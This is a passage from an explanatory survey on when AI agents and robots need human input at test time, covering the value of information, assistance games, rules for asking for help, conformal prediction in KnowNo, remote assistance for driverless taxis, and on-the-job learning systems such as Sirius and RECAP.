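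In the first term the agent sees the input before choosing its action $a$, while in the second it has to choose the same action in every case. Decision theorists have worked with this quantity, the *value of information*, since the 1960s.

The input's value is never negative for an agent that uses it well, because the agent could always ignore it. The value is zero if the agent already knows $\theta$, or if the same action is best whatever $\theta$ is. So an agent can be uncertain about the user and still not need the user. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that an answer to a question can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping with the task. They also subtract the user's effort in reading and answering, so their agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs that effort.

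### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A person wants office supplies, and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how much she prefers paperclips to staples. For her, $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth

$$\theta p + (1 - \theta) q$$

She can make two items in total. The robot can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. It doesn't know $\theta$ and starts by treating every value as equally likely.

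| What the robot has to go on | What it makes | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 of each | 50 |
| One expert demonstration | 90 of whichever item the person made | 67.5 |
| The exact value of $\theta$ | 90 of the preferred item, or 50 of each if $\theta$ is between 4/9 and 5/9 | About 67.8 |

Without any input, the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is 1/2. Ninety paperclips would then be worth 45 on average, so 50 of each is the better choice. An expert who is simply making what she likes best will make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. If the robot sees two paperclips, its average estimate rises to 3/4, and 90 paperclips are worth $90 \times 3/4 = 67.5$. (Acting on the average is the right policy here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a robot that will get no further information.) The last row comes from averaging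 the best choice over all values of $\theta$:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(90\theta,\; 50,\; 90(1-\theta)\big)\, d\theta = \frac{610}{9} \approx 67.8$$

One demonstration is therefore worth 17.5, and everything else the person could tell the robot about her preference would add only about 0.3.

If $\theta$ stays the same, the person can go home after that demonstration. The robot will earn 67.5 on every later job, and her presence could add at most 0.3. But if $\theta$ takes a new random value for each job, the same robot, with the same skills and learning method, earns only 50 whenever she is away, because yesterday's demonstration doesn't help it predict today's preference. If it kept making yesterday's favourite, it would average 45, less than it would earn with no demonstration at all.

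Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to describe apprenticeship learning, the approach of Abbeel and Ng. They define apprenticeship learning as a game with a *learning phase*, in which the human and the robot take turns acting, followed by a *deployment phase*, in which the robot acts independently. They assume that $\theta$ has the same value in both phases. This is reasonable for many factory jobs but would be false for the camera-pointing drone, whose target changed from flight to flight.

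### Why acting expertly may be a poor way to teach

If the person is going to leave after training, she should want the learning phase to be as informative as possible, but an expert demonstration often isn't the most informative one. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. As an expert she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This is the best action available to it, even though it slightly misestimates $\theta$ as exactly 1/2.

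In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. With this strategy, the robot's expected reward is within 0.001 of what it would get if it knew $\theta$ exactly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions in each condition and a robot that learned by maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there. In the illustrated example, a teaching demonstration visited both high-reward areas, and the robot learned a much better map of the rewards. Across the experiment, teaching demonstrations outperformed expert demonstrations on every measure. The teacher was an algorithm, so this doesn't show that people teach this way, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users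 to do so.

A robot can also be so sure that it is watching an expert that no lesson gets through. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Call them A and B. At one point, A requires the next block to go at the side, while for B the person could place it at the side or on top. If she wants A and puts the block at the side, a robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted B would have done the same half of the time. If it gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives A a probability of

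$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

For $b = 0.25$ this is 0.4, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and completes B. Putting the block on top instead also leads to B. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, none of her moves gets her A.

The alternative is a robot that assumes the person knows it is watching. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step for a class of problems in which the person and robot can match goals with actions unambiguously. Other researchers have worried that it will go wrong with users who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what people do, but their experiment was a simple block-building task.

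### Learning the reward first, or helping while still unsure

IRL and the comparison methods used to train chat models are forms of *reward learning*, in which the agent estimates the reward first and acts on it afterwards. Cooperative IRL led to a different approach, now usually known as *assistance*. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

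$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the agent's. Only the person observes $\theta$. The agent never has to finish learning $\theta$. It tries to earn as much of the shared reward as it can, and learns about $\theta$ when that will help. If the person's policy is known, the agent faces the same kind of hidden-goal problem that Javdani and colleagues used for shared autonomy.

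The agent also doesn't adopt the person's wishes as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching people in the morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) lists the flow of preference information from person to machine at runtime as a defining characteristic of this approach, so it naturally describes agents whose users are still present at runtime. Reward learning instead fits the two-phase game, in which the person has to provide the information before deployment.

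Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They showed that an assistant of this kind can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). One advantage is that the assistant can work on the parts of the job that don't depend on what it has yet to learn. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person and a robot each prepare one ingredient or none at every step, and only the person knows the recipe. The robot can respond to each ingredient as the person prepares it, without waiting until it is sure of the recipe.

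The timing of human input also favours assistance. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, note that developers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the person knows least about what would help the agent. In a thesis on assistive robots, Newman (2024) raises the related problem that people who judge abstract situations in advance may want something different during the task. Their advance judgements also can't include preferences that change because of the collaboration itself.

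An agent that expects its user to stay can also learn from mistakes that are easy to fix. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' language-model assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. It simulates possible answers to a question and estimates how much better it could then act. It makes the same calculation for acting now and being corrected. When corrections were possible, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. In a separate test on planning household tasks, where corrections were not possible, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. It also asked only about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how real people would feel about correcting the assistant.

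Still, reward learning has a clear advantage if the person is meant to leave. If the preference is fixed, the two-phase robot in the office-supplies example loses at most 0.3 per job by working alone, and nobody has to stay with it. Assistance is worth the extra complexity mainly where preferences vary, early mistakes are serious or the person will be present anyway.

A third option is to help the person without working out their goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong model of the person's reward could make the assistance directly harmful. It instead trains agents to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens later. This avoids errors from a wrong reward model, but the person has to keep steering because the agent has no goal of its own to work toward.

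### A builder's assistant that can't see the plan

Early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$, each a different house in the block-building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build the house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

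PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early placements were wrong and lost points, which made doing nothing look like the best policy. Since PPO could build houses it had the blueprint for, the main obstacle was missing information rather than a lack of building skill.

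AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from acting on it. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program based on AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then uses these predictions to look ahead and choose an action. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated builder. They based the builder on recordings of five people and combined it with a planning program so that it built at a realistic speed.

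They compared the result with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, and the other had additional training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table gives results with the simulated builder on houses not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
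| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the human expert an average of 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert-trained assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

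The comparison is somewhat unfair to the expert-trained assistant, which had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test an assistant trained with human preference comparisons, because that method is hard to apply to this game. The 179 actions are probably the most useful figure for judging whether the person can leave. Even with the best assistant, the simulated builder did nearly three-quarters as much work as it did alone, and through much of that work it also showed the assistant what to build.

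### When the preference changes every round

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked what learning can still achieve if the person's preference may be different every time. In each of the $T$ rounds of their game, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Over many rounds, the two can settle on what each action means.

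The standard of comparison is the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight. One rule gives the person's action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant's response to each action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of that pair's reward in every such game. They also give algorithms whose total shortfall below this fraction grows at most like $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round.

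If the person and the assistant agree on a code before they start, the person can use a sequence of actions to announce a new set of meanings. The shortfall then grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, which averages 0.01 per round in the same example. That is the slowest growth possible, apart from logarithmic factors, but nobody has shown whether achieving it requires a code.

These guarantees cover the worst case, so ordinary tasks could go much better than 63%. They also require a lot of the person, who must follow a particular learning algorithm, and they assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round. The person's preferences can change, but not in response to what the assistant does. Within these limits, the results show that when $\theta$ keeps changing, practice makes the assistant better at interpreting the person's actions but does not help it in a round where the person takes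 no action.

Assistance games have so far had little practical influence. Lawrence Chan, who worked on them as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that they never gained much traction and were probably too hard to apply to large models. By 2022 the default was the cruder method of training against a reward model, with no person acting alongside the AI. AssistanceZero and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' language assistant suggest that the technical obstacles are shrinking, but the evidence is limited to simulations and one small user study. The fall from 67.5 to 50 in the office-supplies example would happen to any agent that had to work without knowing the day's preference, whether or not its designers used assistance games.

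### Four grades of test-time input

How often a user is needed for information depends on when they know the relevant facts and how easily they can express them.

| Input at test time | When it is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The relevant facts stay the same, or the agent can observe them | The orchard drone on a row it can fly |
| One instruction per task | The user knows what matters at the start and can express it | A robot model given a written instruction |
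| Occasional answers | A few choices depend on the user, and some come up only partway through | Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household assistant |
| Continuous control | The user's wishes form during the task, or the user can express them only by acting | The participants who painted polka dots with a robot arm |

A system's input method can put it in a higher grade than its task requires. The pilots of the camera-pointing drone had to steer toward the target, although they could have identified it with a four-button menu. The Minecraft builders had a complete blueprint and could have given it to the agent in one instruction instead of revealing it through dozens of actions. In both studies, the researchers deliberately hid the goal from the agent to test how well it could infer it. But a painter who decides on each brushstroke only after seeing the last one has no blueprint to give.

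The grade also depends on how much the person loses by giving input. If the person in the office-supplies example would lose more than 17.5 by stopping work to make a demonstration, the robot should make 50 of each without interrupting her. So an agent that works alone may still lack information about what its user wants, because that information isn't worth an interruption.

### Can memory and prediction replace the user?

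People are creatures of habit, and an assistant that remembers them might eventually not need to ask. Suppose that in the office-supplies example the preference carries over from one job to the next with a probability of 90%, and otherwise takes a new random value. A robot that acts on yesterday's demonstration earns an average of

$$0.9 \times 67.5 + 0.1 \times 45 = 65.25$$

A new demonstration would raise this to 67.5, so the demonstration now adds 2.25 instead of 17.5. The person could reasonably stay away on most days.

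But she can't stay away for good. After $n$ jobs the chance that the preference has never changed is $0.9^n$, and the demonstration is useful only while that chance exceeds 2/9. From the 15th job onward, the robot would do better to go back to making 50 of each. Memory still greatly reduces how often she has to give a demonstration, from every job to once every week or two.

The agent may have evidence beyond what the user has told it. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that a robot can learn a lot about people's preferences from a place where they have been living or working, because they have already arranged it partly as they like it. This evidence is especially useful for inferring what the robot should leave alone, which people tend to forget to mention. A robot that relied only on this evidence would tend to keep everything as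 it is, so Shah treats it as a starting point that the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

Prediction works less well if the person doesn't yet know what she wants, because her past behaviour can't reveal preferences she hasn't discovered. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) simulated people who repeatedly choose among options and learn from experience how good each one is. An assistant that allowed for this learning improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew her preferences could do worse than no assistant, because it treated her early experiments as informed choices.

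Some facts are also unpredictable in principle, such as the randomly chosen target in the camera-pointing study. Real tasks are rarely that random, but they have exceptions, like the injured animal in the herd. Giving the agent more sources of information, such as the user's calendar or messages, can reveal some exceptions, but often only because she wrote something down that day. She is then still providing the input indirectly.

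A good predictor can make exceptions harder to handle. Suppose the block-building robot has helped with shape B nine times out of ten, so it starts with a probability of 0.1 for A. When the person puts a block at the side because she wants A today, ordinary IRL raises this to only $0.2/1.1$, or about 18%, and the robot builds B again. The robot's record and arithmetic are correct, but no move available to her would change the outcome. The robot could avoid this by treating her actions as deliberate messages, or by giving her a way to say "A".

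## When should a mostly autonomous agent ask a person for help?

Many agents can handle most situations alone but sometimes meet one they can't. During training, an operator often watches for such moments and takes over. At test time there may be nobody watching, so the agent has to notice the problem itself and ask.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's own choice is wrong, $C$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking. If the person always answers correctly and in time, the agent should ask when

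$$pC > c$$

If the penalty is 50 for an error and 1 for a question, the agent should ask whenever its probability of error $p$ is above 1/50, or 2%. It should therefore ask when it is 97% sure and act when it is 99% sure. This rule is a case of the value of information in which the answer removes all risk of error.

The threshold for asking is low because errors do much more harm than questions, so most questions will turn out to be unnecessary. An agent with a 3% chance of error in every case would ask every time, although it would have been right without help in 97 cases out of 100.

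The person's answer may also be wrong, with probability $q$. Asking then reduces the chance of error only from $p$ to $q$, so the agent should ask when $(p - q)C > c$. If $q$ is 1%, the agent should ask when $p$ is above 3%. If the person is as likely to be wrong as the agent, the agent has no reason to ask, however large $C$ is.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The agent doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it. If it estimates a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 20%, it will act, with an average loss of 10, when asking would have meant a loss of 1. The opposite mistake is much less harmful, since an agent that asks when it had no chance of being wrong loses only 1.

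Good estimates of an agent's error rate are also hard to get. By the $3/n$ rule for testing robots, it takes about 150 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 2%. Those trials only count for similar situations, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation has no such record to rely on.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that rarely asked for help when it should have. The agent, which relied on a single neural network, looked at images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten actions named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh amounted to asking for help and always earned 0.25, so the agent should have chosen it whenever its best guess had less than a 25% chance of being right. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing, for which every digit is wrong,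 and asked for help less than 2% of the time. The network predicts a reward for each digit, and the agent guesses if any of those predictions is above 0.25.

The remedy was to train many networks on the same digits, each from a different random start. Their predictions are similar for digits, which they were all trained on, but often differ for a boot. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 networks and improved its policy for the one that predicted the worst result. When it worked out its policy for one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing images and only 2% of digits. It asked for help on 68% of letters, and most of its guesses were on letters that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*.

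This caution was less reliable when one policy had to cover all the clothing images at once, and the agent asked for help on only 29% of them. The method also needed 2,000 networks for a very simple task. Still, it is encouraging that it worked at all, because nobody had told the agent which action was the safe one or what an unfamiliar image looks like.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

An agent could in principle correct its confidence by acting and seeing how often it is wrong, but only if it can recover from its mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that might make errors it can't undo but can ask a mentor for help.

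In *online learning*, an agent learns while making a long series of decisions. Most methods try the possible behaviours and keep what works, and they count as successful if the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by this standard, but 1,000 irreparable mistakes by a surgical robot would be unacceptable.

Plaut and colleagues therefore score the agent on its chance of getting through every step. At step $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who takes the action $\pi^m(x_t)$. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the probability that action $y$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

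$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Small risks compound over many steps, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. The agent never observes these probabilities, so the mentor's actions are its only source of information about safety.

The agent needs some basis for applying one answer to another situation. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in a similar situation $x'$ is nearly as safe as the mentor's action in the present situation $x$:

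$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly advice goes bad as situations become less alike. The agent doesn't need to know it.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough by itself. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

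For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough. It must belong to a known family of policies that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. (Technically, the family needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are spread out to some degree. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour the family can fit.) An example is the family of policies that brake whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below some fixed value. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

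1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy in the family that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and checks what that policy would do.
3. It looks for a stored example of the mentor taking the same action in a similar situation. If it finds one, it acts. If not, it asks and stores the answer.

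The weights keep down the number of mistakes, and the comparison with stored examples keeps down the risk from each one. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then over $T$ steps the expected regret and the expected number of questions grow no faster than

$$\text{regret: } T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T \qquad\qquad \text{questions: } T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} \log T$$

The regret shrinks to zero, so in the long run the agent is almost as safe as the mentor. The share of steps on which it asks for help also shrinks to zero. If $n = 1$ and we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks on 10% of steps in a run of a million and on 1% in a run of a trillion.

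The mentor still can't leave. The total number of questions in that example rises from 100,000 to 10 billion, and the next situation could always be unlike any stored example. Training never reaches a point where it is finished and the algorithm stops asking. In HIL-SERL, by contrast, the operator can leave after training.

The upper limit on the share of steps with questions also falls very slowly for complicated situations. With $n = 10$, as for the camera-pointing drone, the same formula gives a limit of 72% over a million steps, and the limit would fall to 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

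The guarantee also requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy based only on what the agent can see. It therefore covers an agent that lacks competence, but it would not cover the camera-pointing drone, whose pilot acts on private information. And since regret compares the agent with the mentor, the guarantee means little if the mentor is reckless.

### Asking when several plans remain plausible

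A robot that plans with a language model can use the model's scores for different plans to decide when to ask for help, even if it has no useful measure of how similar two situations are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that does this. The language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps the options that score above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

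In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. The model scores the plastic bowl 0.44, the metal one 0.41, and its other suggestions below 0.1. Only the two bowls score above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks which one the person means. A robot that always took the highest-scoring option would have chosen correctly, but by a margin of only 0.03, and microwaving the metal bowl could have started a fire.

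The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The developers collect example scenarios, here 400, and label the correct next step in each. They record the score that the model gave to each correct step. For a target of 85%, they set the threshold so that at least 341 of the 400 correct steps reach it. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its correct step is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so it reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In general, if $C(x)$ is the set of options that remain in scenario $x$ and $y$ is the correct one, the *coverage guarantee* is

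$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the user is willing to accept. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky set of 400 examples.) If the person always picks the correct option when it is in the set, the robot's success rate is also at least $1 - \epsilon$. For tasks with several steps, the developers calibrate on the lowest score that any correct step received during the task, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

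Unlike the cost rule, this guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, KnowNo still met its planning target by asking for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the original model.

KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

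| Task | Target | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (several steps) | 75% | 38% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps |
| Kitchen (one step) | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

These robots were far from mostly autonomous, largely because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. A fairer comparison is with a simpler method that adds options to the set until their scores reach a chosen total. At the same rate of correct plans, it asked for help in 81% of kitchen trials.

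The kitchen robot missed its target because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The robot chose correctly 87% of the time but couldn't always carry out the plan. The guarantee also fails if the robot misidentifies the objects in front of it or the person gives a wrong answer. Perhaps most importantly for a home robot, it fails if new scenarios differ from the 400 examples. Someone would then have to label new examples, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer tasks.

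Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all scenarios and ignores how serious each error is, so a robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its errors in the most dangerous scenarios. It could also act when it is probably wrong. Suppose the five options score 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Only the first is above 0.21, so the robot would act without asking. If those scores were accurate, it would have a 70% chance of being wrong, and under the cost rule it should ask about anything that mattered.

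### Choosing what to ask for

KnowNo always asks the same kind of question, but an agent may need different kinds of help at different times. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) trained an agent to find objects in simulated houses. The agent could ask for a description of where it was, a fuller description of the goal, or an easier destination about halfway to the goal, called a *subgoal*.

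The agent learned when to ask by reinforcement learning. It received a small penalty for every request and every move, and a larger penalty for stopping in the wrong place, which depended on the distance to the goal. It therefore learned how much each kind of answer improved its results, without explicitly estimating its chance of error.

| Test | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
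| Familiar house, new starting room | 43.4% | 85.8% |
| Familiar house, new kind of object | 16.4% | 78.2% |
| Unfamiliar house | 3.0% | 19.8% |

The agent's success rate in unfamiliar houses rose nearly sevenfold, but it started so low that the agent still failed four times out of five. The agent made about five requests for every eleven moves. An agent that made the same number of each kind of request, but timed most of them at random, succeeded 12.7% of the time, so good timing accounts for a substantial part of the gain. The trained agent usually asked about the goal once, at the start, and asked for subgoals in the middle of the task, after it had run into difficulty.

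In unfamiliar houses, the agent was limited mainly by its ability to follow the advice. When the researchers replaced its navigation with a program that reached every subgoal perfectly, success rose to 92.6%. The helper was also a program, which always had the shortest route available and, unlike a person, didn't tire of questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' 2026 household assistant makes a similar trade-off between the value of an answer and the burden of asking.

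### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff help the vehicles. Most replied that the staff advise but never drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's reply describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject. Specially trained Waymo staff can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February they had done this only in training. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

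A Waymo car continues to make its own decisions while it waits for an answer. Answers take seconds, and the company says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over. Motional's car typically stops first, then sends a proposed plan for staff to approve or change. If they can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and someone may have to go to it.

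Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could proceed confidently. This fits the cost rule, because a question can take only a few seconds of someone's time and doesn't stop the car. But the rule assumes that the answer arrives in time to prevent the error. Waymo says its requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions, so the car has to make the most urgent decisions alone, however uncertain it is.

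According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio is an average, because each request goes to whoever is free. The burden of a request also depends on how busy the staff are. Zoox, another taxi company, says it will call in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer taxis available if its staff are overloaded.

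*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help. But Waymo had 70 people on duty around the clock, which is about 11,800 hours of work a week, and its cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, so staff spent at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on the average ride. The real figure is probably much lower, since staff also wait for requests and deal with collisions and towing.

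The senator's report also describes a case in which the help was wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was able to reject bad advice but didn't do so here. A car that asks for help because it is unsure may also struggle to judge the answer. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why the cost rule should include $q$.

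The companies expect to need less help over time. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, partly because the cars have become better at changing lanes. These are shares of requests, so they don't show how much the total fell. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially but gives no figures.

The number of helpers may not fall even if each car needs less help. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of helpers to cars, that fleet would need about 470 people on duty at once. If each car needed half as much help, the fleet would still need more than 230.

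## Where does the line between training time and test time break down?

The flights on which a pilot corrected the orchard drone were practice, so it was easy to call them training. Other robots learn from a person's corrections while doing their actual job, so the same period is both training time and test time.

### Learning on the job

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a working robot arm and takes over when it is failing or about to fail. They describe the human–robot team as having a single policy:

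$$\pi(a \mid s) = I_H(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + \big(1 - I_H(s)\big)\,\pi_R(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the person's policy, $\pi_R$ is the robot's, and $I_H$ is 1 when the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. The aim is to improve $\pi_R$ and make interventions rarer.

Work and training run side by side in rounds. While the robot works with its latest policy, a program uses the data from earlier rounds to train the next one. The program uses behavioural cloning but gives some examples more weight than others. Corrections make up half of the training mixture, however few there are. The 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, get no weight at all, because the operator was probably reacting to a mistake in them. Each example's weight is the new share of its type divided by the original share. The original shares in this table are made up:

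| Type of data | Original share | New share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 70% | 35% | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones (fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods). The human–robot team always succeeded, which is little evidence of the robot's own ability, so they also tested $\pi_R$ by itself after each round. After three rounds, it did better than the comparison methods on all four tasks. The operator's share of the steps also fell, but the operator still had to watch constantly.

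We can still separate training time from test time here if we consider one version of the policy at a time. A takeover in round 2 is test-time help for the policy running in that round and training data for later versions.

### RECAP

RECAP applies a similar cycle to a large vision-language-action model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$: a VLA That Learns From Experience*, developed it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. After initial training on demonstrations, it works like this:

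1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. An operator may also take over to correct large mistakes.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete.
3. The program uses these predictions to label the robot's actions as better or worse than expected. It labels all human corrections as good.
4. The model trains on everything, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. The developers then repeat the cycle.

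When the robot is in use, the label is always set to "good", so the model produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

The corrections are optional. For folding T-shirts, the researchers ran two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections, and successful folds per hour rose by 50%. For assembling boxes, each round had 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with one, and output doubled in the second round. Another RECAP-trained model made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break.

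Even the T-shirt robot needed people during its training. Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous, because people still label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene between attempts. But the outcome labels are needed only for learning, since a robot can fold a shirt without anyone recording that it did.

### Updating the policy within the session

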